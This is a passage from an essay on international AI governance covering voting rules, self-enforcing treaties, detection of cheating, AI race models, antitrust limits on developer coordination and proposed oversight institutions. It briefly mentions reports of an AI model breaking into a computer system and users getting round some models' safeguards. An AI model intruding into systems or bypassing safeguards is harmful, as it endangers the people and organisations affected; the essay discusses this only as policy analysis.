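Consensus protects each state from terms that would leave it worse off, but it also lets a state demand far more than protection. Suppose nine states would gain 2 each from a rule and a tenth would lose 1. The nine could compensate the tenth for its loss and keep 17 of their 18. But because the tenth can block the rule, it may ask for 10, and the nine may refuse or spend years arguing. A majority vote removes this power, but it can also pass a rule that does more harm than good. If six states gain 1 each and four lose 3 each, the rule passes even though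 it leaves the group 6 worse off overall.

Neither consensus nor majority voting settles whether people have reason to accept the result. Under consensus, every government has at least declined to object, though a small state may stay silent because it depends on a larger one. A majority of states may represent a minority of the world's people, since China and India have over a third of the population but only two of the General Assembly's 193 votes. The Assembly also counts only votes for and against, not abstentions, so the 79 states that supported the November 2026 draft on AI governance cast 58% of the counted votes but made up only 41% of the members.

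If rules on frontier AI were set by majority vote, the few states with leading developers could lose the vote and ignore the result. A double majority is a possible compromise. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten their limits on chemicals by a two-thirds vote if it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An AI agreement could require separate majorities among states with frontier developers and states without them. If only two states had frontier developers, though, each would have a veto, because a majority of that group would require both. If the agreement used these votes only for technical updates and required consensus for new obligations, a majority could not impose new obligations, and a veto in these votes could block only updates.

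### Agreement on rules without agreement on reasons

Governments that disagree about why AI is dangerous may still agree on what to do about it. Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) describes how judges who disagree about fundamental principles can agree on the outcome of a case and on a fairly narrow explanation for it. When an abstract question divides them, they turn to something more specific. Sunstein considers this a source of social stability and a way for people who disagree deeply to show one another respect.

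The same approach could work for the security of model weights. One state might want developers to guard the weights to keep terrorists from using the model, another to protect its companies' trade secrets, and a third to slow down a rival. All three can sign a rule on who may handle the weights and how developers must store them. They would only waste time by first trying to decide which reason was right.

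Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas have applied Sunstein's idea to AI policy, where some researchers worry mainly about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and others about far more capable future systems. They argue that the two groups could support the same measures on disinformation, military AI and the publication of research that could be misused, and would have more influence if they did so together. They think such an agreement suits cases where the underlying dispute won't end soon and the practical problem is urgent.

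Rival states have much less in common than researchers who share a field. The researchers mostly need to stop competing for policymakers' attention, while states must also decide who bears the burdens of an agreement. Agreeing on what to do without agreeing on why does not settle how to divide those burdens, so an incompletely theorized agreement must still leave each government at least as well off as it would be without one.

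Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement of this kind can also be brittle, because the parties have not worked out where their shared support ends. In the earlier example, if a developer decided to publish the weights, the state that cared about trade secrets would not object, since the secrets belong to the developer. The state that feared terrorists would be alarmed, but the rule might not cover the case. They also note that settling on a measure early can end a discussion that would have led both sides to a better measure.

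### When vagueness postpones the conflict

Their most serious worry is that the parties may agree only on a broad principle, such as that developers should act responsibly, which would hide the disagreement without producing any action. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, counts agreement on abstractions such as freedom of speech as a second kind of incompletely theorized agreement, and thinks it crucial to making constitutions. But many countries have courts that can later decide what an abstract phrase in their constitution requires, while an AI treaty may have no such court.

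UN Security Council Resolution 1441 shows the danger of agreeing on ambiguous wording. The Council adopted it unanimously in November 2002, after eight weeks of negotiations. It found Iraq in "material breach" of its duty to disarm and threatened "serious consequences", but did not contain the phrase that usually authorises force. When the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, they claimed that the resolution gave them authority, while France and Russia maintained that it did not. Byers argues that members chose the ambiguous wording knowingly, because governments that had worked so hard to secure or deny an authorisation could hardly have overlooked the ambiguity.

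He also defends the choice, arguing that states opposed to the war could hope to prevent or delay it. And since the United States seemed determined to act anyway, an unclear text may have damaged the general rules on force less than an open breach would have. But the delay lasted little more than four months, and nobody can tell how much worse a clear text would have been for the rules.

A dispute postponed by vague terms can also become harder to resolve. In their 1994 peace treaty, Israel and Jordan promised to cooperate in finding Jordan another 50 million cubic metres of drinking water a year, but did not specify where it would come from or who would pay. *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive* (Fischhendler, 2008), a study of how the two countries carried out their water agreement, found that ambiguity helps negotiators finish but is much harder to clarify later when political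 and natural conditions are unstable. Past a certain threshold, it found, a disagreement can quickly escalate into a conflict. This evidence comes from one water agreement, but if instability is the cause, vague terms are less suitable for AI than for water, because the technology may change greatly between signature and the first dispute.

Postponing a disagreement can favour one side. Byers suggests that the contradictory provision on plants favours the states that wanted patents, because later negotiators will read it in the light of an agreement whose purpose is to protect intellectual property. Similarly, if a treaty is written mainly to spread access to AI, later negotiators could read a vague safety clause in a way that favours access.

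These cases are evidence against vague obligations, but not against omitting the reasons for them. If a rule requires a developer to report a break-in by its agents within 72 hours, an inspector can tell whether the developer complied even if the rule does not explain why break-ins matter. The inspector could not tell if the rule required only "timely" reports. If negotiators cannot agree on a number, they can at least name a body to interpret "timely" and set a deadline for it to do so.

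## Keeping rivals in an agreement

An agreement with clear terms that benefit every government can still fail, because a government may gain even more if the others keep the terms and it does not. No world police force exists to make states honour treaties, so the agreement has to be self-enforcing: each member must gain more by keeping it than by leaving.

### Why most countries stay out

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett examined what such agreements can achieve. Suppose 20 countries could each restrain a dangerous activity. A country that does so loses 10 units, and every country, including that one, gains 3. If all 20 restrain the activity, each gets 20 × 3 − 10 = 50. If only one country restrains it, that country gets 3 − 10 = −7, so without an agreement no country does and each gets 0.

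Suppose there are 20 countries, and each one that restrains itself loses 10 but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. Countries that sign the agreement decide together whether restraint is worthwhile. With four members, each receives 4 × 3 = 12 and loses 10, so they go ahead and each gains 2. If one left, the other three would receive only 3 × 3 = 9 each and would stop. The leaver would end up with 0, so it stays. With five members, each gains 15 − 10 = 5, but a member that left would gain 12, because the other four would continue. Membership therefore settles at four. The members gain 2 each and the 16 outsiders gain 12 each, for a total of 200, compared with 1,000 if all 20 countries restrained themselves.

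Economists call a group internally stable if no member would gain by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider would gain by joining. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) applies both tests to space debris. It also cites research suggesting that agreements may attract more members, and do more good, when countries differ in their costs and benefits. Countries differ greatly in this way on AI, where restraint by the United States or China would matter far more than restraint by most of the other 191 UN members.

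An agreement can have wide membership even when its members gain little from it. If each country's restraint gave every country only 0.6, it would take 17 members to cover each member's cost of 10 (17 × 0.6 = 10.2), and an agreement among 17 would be stable. But each member would gain just 0.2, and even full cooperation would give each country only 2. A long list of signatures is therefore weak evidence that a declaration achieves much.

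Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, object that the consensus about small groups rests on particular formulas for costs and benefits. The formula used here, in which each extra country adds the same amount, may well not suit AI. If one reckless developer anywhere could cause a disaster, restraint by 19 countries might be worth almost nothing, and the whole benefit of 60 would arrive only when the last one joined. Each country would then lose 50 by leaving, so all 20 would stay. But a single government that thinks the danger is imaginary can ruin such an agreement.

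Countries that expect to deal with each other for years could also threaten to abandon restraint for good if anyone leaves. In the original example, a country that left the full group would get 57 instead of 50 in the first year and nothing afterwards. But each of the other 19 countries would lose 47 a year by carrying out the threat, so they would be tempted to forgive the country that left. Barrett allowed only threats that members would not later renegotiate away, and was still pessimistic.

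### How the Montreal Protocol changed the incentives

Every UN member has joined the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. Its drafters made staying out expensive by requiring members to stop buying the controlled chemicals from non-members, and later to stop selling to them.

In the example with 20 countries, a country that stays out avoids a net loss of 7, because its own restraint would lose it 10 and gain it only 3. Suppose that each member's trade ban imposes a loss of 0.5 on an outsider. Ten members can impose a loss of 5, which is too little to make an outsider join. Fifteen can impose a loss of 7.5, so the sixteenth country joins and the rest follow. The difficulty is getting the first 15 to join. The Montreal Protocol therefore took effect only once at least 11 states that accounted for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so no early member had to bear the losses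 with only a few others.

The Montreal Protocol's fund for poorer countries lowered the cost of joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members had agreed to set up the fund. The expert panels showed governments that they could afford tighter limits. Once members voted to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covered, the change bound all of them without a new round of ratification. In 1987 members had planned to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main group of these chemicals, by the end of the century. By 1992 rich countries had agreed to stop using CFCs by 1996.

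Favorable circumstances greatly helped the Montreal Protocol. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell their replacements. American officials also estimated that the benefits to the United States of cutting CFCs would exceed the costs even if no other country made cuts. In the example, this is like a country gaining 12 instead of 3 from its own restraint, which would lead it to act without any treaty. The protocol is therefore weaker evidence that a treaty can keep rivals in an agreement than its membership suggests.

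*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the closest parallels for AI, which are proposals to pool research, share AI resources with states behind the frontier, and have certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. Sharing resources would serve the same purpose as the fund, although states can withdraw access to a model more easily than money they have already paid. Expert panels and quick adjustment of limits should also work well for AI, which needs them more because it changes faster.

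Trade measures would only partly carry over to AI. Few companies make advanced chips, so members could cut off an outsider's supply, but they would lose sales. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the US government agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by the company's chief executive. A ban would also do the least harm to a state that can make its own chips, and that state's membership would probably matter most.

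AI lacks the kind of substitutes that made CFCs easier to phase out. A refrigerator maker could switch to another coolant, but a developer that holds back its most capable model may have nothing equal to sell. Narrower rules leave more room for substitutes. A developer that may not publish a model's weights can still sell access to the model, and one that may not release unmonitored agents can release monitored ones. Frontier AI has few producers, as the CFC industry did, but copying a model is much easier than building a chemical plant.

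### When cheating pays

A country can also sign and then cheat. Suppose secret cheating gains it 10, and it loses 40 if the others find out and punish it. Cheating does not pay if

probability of detection × loss if caught > gain

so detection must exceed 10/40, or 25%. This assumes that the cheat keeps its gain even when caught. If getting caught also wipes out the gain, detection need only exceed 20%, since 0.2 × 40 = 0.8 × 10.

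Other members may not carry out the punishment, because sanctions also hurt the states that impose them. If a state considering cheating sees only a 50% chance of punishment after detection, its expected loss if caught falls to 20, and the detection rate needed to deter it doubles to 50%. False alarms also raise the required rate. Even if punishment is certain, when monitors wrongly accuse honest states 10% of the time, an honest state expects to lose 4, and the detection rate must exceed 35% to make cheating worse than honesty.

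Scientists can detect violations of the ozone treaty by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, which the treaty had banned, were rising. Air measurements linked much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions then fell. A forbidden training run releases nothing that a foreign laboratory can sample, so members of an AI agreement would have to pay for the detection methods described earlier.

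The economist David McEvoy finds that costly enforcement makes fewer agreements worthwhile, but that those that do form have more members. In the first example, if inspections cost each member 3, restraint costs each member 13 in all. Four members no longer break even, but five do, because each receives 5 × 3 = 15 and so gains 2. The 15 outsiders now get 15 each, and the total gain rises from 200 to 235. McEvoy likewise finds that total welfare can be higher when members pay for enforcement.

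### When one breach is enough

The detection condition works poorly if a single successful breach gives a lasting advantage. Suppose a secret training run would give a state a lead worth 10 a year for 20 years. The gain is 200, so a punishment of 40 would not deter the state even if detection were certain. A state with a large enough lead might also be able to ignore the punishment.

Inspectors would have to stop the run before it succeeded. If a state caught in time loses 40 and gets none of the 200, they must catch it more than 200/240, or 83%, of the time to deter cheating. Speed matters as much as accuracy, since inspectors who find every violation but take a year to do it cannot stop a run that finishes in six months.

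Members can also reduce the lead a state gains by leaving first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) models two states that can keep an agreement or break it and restart a dangerous race. Whether the agreement holds depends crucially on how much leaving first improves a state's chance of winning. That advantage is smaller if the state's rival can resume the race just as quickly. A quick response therefore reduces the disadvantage of chips that only report whether a state is complying, which seem less reliable than chips that enforce the rules because a state can defect suddenly.

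For example, suppose winning is worth 100 more than losing, and a restarted race brings a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses 200. The expected loss from leaving first is 20. If leaving first raises a state's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, the state gains 10 and the agreement holds. If it raises the chance to 80%, the state gains 30 and the agreement breaks down. The result depends on both states accepting the 10% estimate. A government that put the chance of catastrophe at 2% would leave in either case.

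Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one line of technology and the leader shares discoveries from other fields in return. They show that such a pact can sometimes be self-enforcing. When the rewards of leading are high, however, it works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. One likely reason is that a close rival has too good a chance of winning to stop competing, while a distant one poses too little threat for the leader to share its discoveries. Safety research is not a reliable way out of a race either, because *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that states may respond to a safer technology by taking more risks with it.

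### Does sharing information make a race safer?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model in which knowing more about each other can make rivals more reckless. Bohr, by contrast, expected openness to calm the rivalry between states.

In their model, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each of the other teams, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, *e*, runs from 0, when teams do not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more capability matters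 compared with cutting corners on safety.

If two teams have an enmity of 1 and neither knows even its own capability, both choose the same safety level, *s*, and each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s*, so the team gains *s*ε/μ. But it adds a risk of ε to the half of the races it would have won anyway, which loses it ε/2. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/2, so with μ = 2 both teams choose full safety.

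Now suppose the rivals know each other's capabilities, and the leader has 1.2 and the laggard 1.0. A laggard that drops every precaution scores 1.0. To stay ahead, the leader can choose a safety level of only 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If the gap were 1 or more, the leader could be completely safe.

When each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses a safety level of *x*/2, up to a maximum of 1. Only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

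| Setting | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the teams are safest when they know neither team's capability. But in the last row, where the teams are less hostile, they are safer knowing both capabilities than knowing only their own, so the popular summary that information raises the danger is overstated. With five teams instead of two, the three figures in the first row become 60%, 67% and 67%, which is one reason Armstrong and colleagues favour mergers.

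The model leaves out luck, because the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the other assumptions for two states but make the outcome uncertain. A state's chance of winning is

1 ÷ [1 + exp(−*m* × lead)]

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and *m* is "decisiveness", or how much a small lead counts. With a lead of 0.2, the state ahead wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 98% of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

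If luck plays a large part, cutting corners improves a state's chances very little, and two close rivals that can see each other's capability soon become more careful. Public knowledge is then safer than private knowledge, because states that are far apart in capability learn this and compete less. Public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, this happens when *m* is 6, where a state with a lead of 0.2 wins 77% of the time. States that don't know any state's capability, including their own, are still at least as safe as states that know only their own.

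An extension of the model also drops the assumption that only the winner's safety matters. If both states run risky tests, each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so both become less cautious. When both states' safety counts equally and enmity is 0.9, the safety level in the case without information falls by 45%, unless both would otherwise have had more than enough safety.

Decisiveness probably rises as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much better what a bomb would take, and research had become secret. If AI follows this pattern, states should start sharing information about their capabilities early, before they know what reaching the goal will take.

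The other historical evidence is thinner. Emery-Xu and colleagues match one race to each of the four combinations of public or private knowledge and a large or small gap. In one, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile force in the late 1950s. The United States believed it was behind and built up quickly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. This fits the prediction that states take risks when they wrongly believe they are behind. But one case for each combination cannot test a theory, and some cases fit their combination poorly. South Africa's secret nuclear programme is the example of a small gap with a capable leader, although South Africa was far behind both superpowers.

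Both models concern information about who is ahead. They assume the teams already know how dangerous corner-cutting is, so they do not cover a test result that reveals an unexpected danger. Such a result could make every team expect less from winning and slow them all down, even where news of a rival's progress would speed them up. States that fear a race can therefore share incident reports and safety findings first, and be more cautious about sharing rankings of their best AI models. The two kinds of information are hard to separate in practice, since a report that an AI model broke into a computer system also shows what the model can do.

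### Firms as parties

Treaties bind states rather than the developers that decide what to train. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) warns that countries may sign safety agreements while secretly continuing development through classified programmes or private companies. A developer can also move its work to a country outside the agreement without moving its headquarters. Chinese developers did something similar by renting computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres, a loophole that the US government addressed with an interim rule in November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. The EU avoids part of this problem by applying its AI Act to every provider that sells in its market, wherever it trains its models. This approach does not work for models that a developer uses only internally.

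A government that depends on a firm may be reluctant to punish it. Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days of its chief executive's resignation in November, and the board reinstated him after President Trump lobbied it directly. Nvidia makes chips and does not lead in frontier models, but a government might well protect a leading developer in the same way. If a government halves its developer's penalty for cheating, from 40 to 20, the detection rate needed to deter cheating rises from 25% to 50%. Governments could reduce the temptation to protect a developer by buying from several and letting inspectors from other member states report violations directly to all members.

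Developers might instead agree among themselves, but competition law limits what they can agree on. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower frontier development and asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Six days later, subscribers to four AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Much of their case rests on executives' public endorsements of Amodei's essay, which are not in themselves an agreement. In November a judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust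 Class Action*), but that ruling does not settle whether the companies made a deal.

The legal risk is still real. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or innovation, and that the law on joint research gives only partial protection. Good motives may not protect the firms. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider their argument that price competition would make buildings unsafe.

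European law poses a similar risk, which an American waiver would not remove. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for working together on cleaner exhausts and then agreeing not to do better than the law required. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge suggests that AI developers should have stressed joint safety protocols and presented slower releases as merely a consequence.

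How much competition law restricts companies depends on what they want to do together. American authorities said in 2014 that competitors could share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this as a useful model for sharing information about AI vulnerabilities, but notes that it does not necessarily cover the pace of development or the timing of releases. OpenAI was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind in September without a waiver, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Competition law is therefore a weak reason for not warning a rival about a dangerous fault, though it is a much stronger reason for refusing to agree on a release date.

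### Remedies for the competition problem

Most experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal antitrust exemption, though many would welcome official guidance. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. These letters offer limited assurance. Lent and Schwartz (2026) point out in *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One* that the department relaunched the programme in July 2026 and withdrew a 1987 letter four weeks later. Customers could also still sue a company that had a letter.

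Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. The exemption would protect the exchanges that are easiest to justify, but it would not let companies agree on how fast to develop their models.

A broad antitrust exemption would let rival AI companies cooperate, but it could also help the leading ones keep others out. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, who objects to a small group of companies writing the rules. Gomez's company competes with them, but his point holds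 because smaller rivals would have to follow standards they had no part in setting.

A waiver would not make a slowdown self-enforcing either. If three developers hold back, a fourth gets the safety benefit and can also take their customers, so it has even more reason to stay out than the 16 outsiders in the example with 20 countries. A legislature can avoid both difficulties by setting the limit itself and applying it to every developer that sells in its market. The companies then don't need an agreement among themselves, and smaller rivals can object before the limit becomes law. The limit would not cover foreign developers that sell only elsewhere, so governments would still have to persuade one another to adopt the same limit.

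## Proposed international institutions

Governments that agree on a limit for AI still need a body to check compliance and decide what follows a breach. The boldest plan for such a body came in 1946, when the United States proposed an international atomic energy authority that would do the dangerous work itself and hold the resulting knowledge.

### An authority that owns the danger

*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, came from a committee chaired by Dean Acheson of the State Department and a group of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. It rejects the obvious scheme, in which nations promise not to build bombs and inspectors check on them. Making fuel for a power station takes mostly the same steps as making it for a bomb, so inspectors would have to guess at a government's intentions.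 They would also need to know as much as the engineers they watched, and few good engineers would want to spend their careers policing others.

The consultants therefore wanted an Atomic Development Authority to control the world's uranium and thorium mines and own every plant that could make bomb material. Nations could still do work that the consultants considered safe, such as medical research. This would make inspection easier, because any mine or enrichment plant outside the Authority would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose.

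The Authority would also do its own research, even on atomic explosives, because if it fell behind it might not recognise a new route to a bomb. It would spread its plants and stocks among many countries, so a government that seized those on its own soil would not gain a monopoly.

### The order of steps

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American proposal to a UN commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would release its technical secrets in stages. It would not stop making bombs or dispose of its stock until the controls were working.

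The plan would have required the Soviet Union to let in surveyors, who would learn where its mines and factories were, while only the United States had atomic bombs. If the plan then collapsed, the United States would keep both its bombs and the surveyors' information. The Acheson-Lilienthal report had presented this to American readers as a merit, since a breakdown during the transition would leave their country in a favourable position.

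Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, while committees worked out how to exchange information and enforce control. The veto would stay. The United States would thus have had to give up its bombs in reliance on a closed state's promises. The Soviet government also objected that an authority owning mines and factories would interfere in its internal affairs, and it expected a majority friendly to Washington to run the authority. In 1947 it accepted regular inspection, but mainly of plants that states had declared.

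The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, and the next month a new law barred officials from sharing atomic secrets even with Britain. That autumn, scientists from the countries on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, including the Soviet Union, found no technical reason why international control could not work, though they had to rely largely on published information. In December the commission endorsed the American approach to control by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union never accepted it, and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

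Historians disagree about whether a better offer would have succeeded. Barton Bernstein concludes in *The Quest for Security* (1974) that neither government was ready to take the risks the other required. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) describes Stalin as determined to have his own bomb, which suggests that changing the veto or the timetable would not have mattered much. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe find in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that radical plans can win broad support when a technology looks dangerous enough, but that this support can be tenuous and cynical.

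Espionage fits Holloway's account. Soviet agents had already obtained a description of the plutonium bomb, so the secrets Washington meant to release late were worth less to Moscow than most Americans supposed. The order of steps would still be a problem for AI, because inspectors keep what they learn in a state's data centres, while a state that has promised to pause training can resume it within days.

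### Inspectors and certifiers

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sorted early proposals by function. It described a commission to build scientific agreement, an organisation to set and monitor standards, a partnership to widen access to AI, and a joint project on safety research. Three years later, the UN Panel does the scientific work, and China has founded an organisation that promises to widen access. No global body yet monitors developers or runs a joint safety project.

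Proposals for monitoring often start from the IAEA, which inspects plants that states own and so attempts much of what the Acheson-Lilienthal report thought hopeless. OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the most capable systems would probably need something similar, and Guterres welcomed the idea. The UN's advisory body considered an agency in 2024 but left it for later, in case the risks grew. Chesterman, who was the body's principal researcher, recalls in *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) that governments that year had neither the will nor the money for an ambitious institutional design. He argues that major new institutions require a crisis, though he grants that the Montreal Protocol shows swift action is sometimes possible.

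An AI agency would collect declarations from developers and states, keep them confidential and send inspectors to check them. A board of governments would decide whether anyone had broken the rules. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology, and a similar board for AI would give the United States and China a large say over findings about their own firms.

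*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a body that would examine national regulators instead of developers. It would certify countries whose regulators met international standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products and chips with uncertified ones. Civil aviation has a similar arrangement, in which a UN agency audits how each state oversees its airlines. Confidential information about a model would stay with the developer's national regulator. This makes the design attractive to a state with a leading developer, but other states would have to trust that regulator.

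The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such trust can fail. Other countries had relied heavily on the American regulator's approval of the aircraft, and the regulator had left much of the checking to Boeing's employees. Two crashes killed 346 people. After the second, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft two days before the United States did. A country that relies on foreign certificates therefore needs to keep the power to act on its own.

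Certification also needs agreed standards, which are only starting to appear. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise counted the approval of a first European standard supporting the AI Act among the summer's successes, and noted that New York and California had coordinated on defining AI incidents.

### A shared laboratory

Other proposals return to the idea that an international body should do the research itself. The mildest are modelled on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance* (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024) sets out the case that states would pool more resources than any of them could provide alone and draw talent away from private firms. Governments would also rely less on companies to shape the rules for their own products.

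CERN's convention requires it to publish its results, which a laboratory with dangerous models could not safely do. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) accept this in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, which proposes a laboratory that would work under high security and be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. This proposal comes closest to the atomic authority of 1946. It would need the consent of the states that would have to give up their own programmes, which the atomic authority lacked.

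In late 2025, the European Commission began a more modest scheme, a pilot called RAISE that pools computing power, data and talent for using AI in science. It covers one region and does not restrict what others build.

### A ceiling on training

A treaty could instead forbid the most dangerous work everywhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, published a draft called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

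The 16-chip limit is consistent with the ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips would take almost five years to reach that ceiling. But they would reach 10²² operations in 18 days, so an unregistered cluster could still carry out runs that the coalition wants to monitor.

The draft would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer, because better methods could let small clusters do what only large ones can do now. Some body would have to decide which ideas to forbid and read enough unpublished work to keep the list current. It might come to know more than anyone else about the quickest route to the superintelligence it was meant to prevent, and the atomic authority would have been in the same position with atomic weapons.

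MIRI acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Kratsios's rejection of global governance at the Security Council in September 2026 suggests that the US government still lacks it.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 states signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale*. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reports that China was the first to ratify the agreement. The Russian site Klerk.ru reports that Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November. It is unclear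 whether enough states have ratified the agreement for it to be in force.

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes WAICO as having a Council of members that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The organisation will train people, match countries that need AI with those that supply it, and support the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mainly post-Soviet states, also lists common technical standards and support for open-source AI among its tasks. None of these tasks requires developers to disclose test results or gives inspectors access to data centres.

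Guterres told the conference in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO's size gives it some claim to broader representation. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that 37 of its members have nearly half of the world's population, though China alone accounts for more than a third of that share. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that no G7 or EU country was among the 29 signatories.

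Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said it had few African participants. SESEC's list contradicts the second claim, since 10 of the original 29 are African states. The criticism about commitments is stronger, because little is known about WAICO's funding or how it will work.

The experts in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) disagree about the purpose of the organization (WAICO). Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 expects China to use it to make its state-centred approach look normal, by training officials and setting standards. Veronika Blablová, a researcher at the Slovak institute CEIAS, thinks WAICO mostly brings together what China already does with individual countries, and that Chinese norms may spread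 more through Chinese models than through documents. Both could be right, since a ministry that builds its services on one country's models will find that country's standards easiest to adopt. Blablová also thinks WAICO could help if it encouraged stricter testing, because studies have found that users can get round the safeguards of some leading Chinese models more easily than those of comparable Western ones.

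### The same questions for every design

Most of these bodies exist only on paper, so some of the answers below follow from the institution that a design copies:

| Design | Who supplies information | Who stores it | Who may see it | Who decides | What limits a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic authority (1946) | Its own mines, plants and laboratories | The authority | Its staff, and nations in stages | The authority, with the Security Council for punishment | Plants spread among countries |
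| Inspection agency | Developers and states, with checks by inspectors | The agency | Inspectors; members see mainly conclusions | A board of states | Seats for every region; states can refuse particular inspectors |
| Certification | Developers, to their own regulator | National regulators | The regulator, and auditors in part | The certifying body; members apply the trade limits | Most secrets stay at home, where the regulator may favour its own firms |
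| Joint laboratory | Its own researchers | The laboratory | Its staff, and others as members agree | Member states | Staff from many countries; little else if it has no rivals |
| Training treaty | Chip makers, data centre owners and intelligence agencies | The coalition's technical body | Its inspectors and experts | A coalition led by the United States and China | The two leaders watch each other; other states have less protection |
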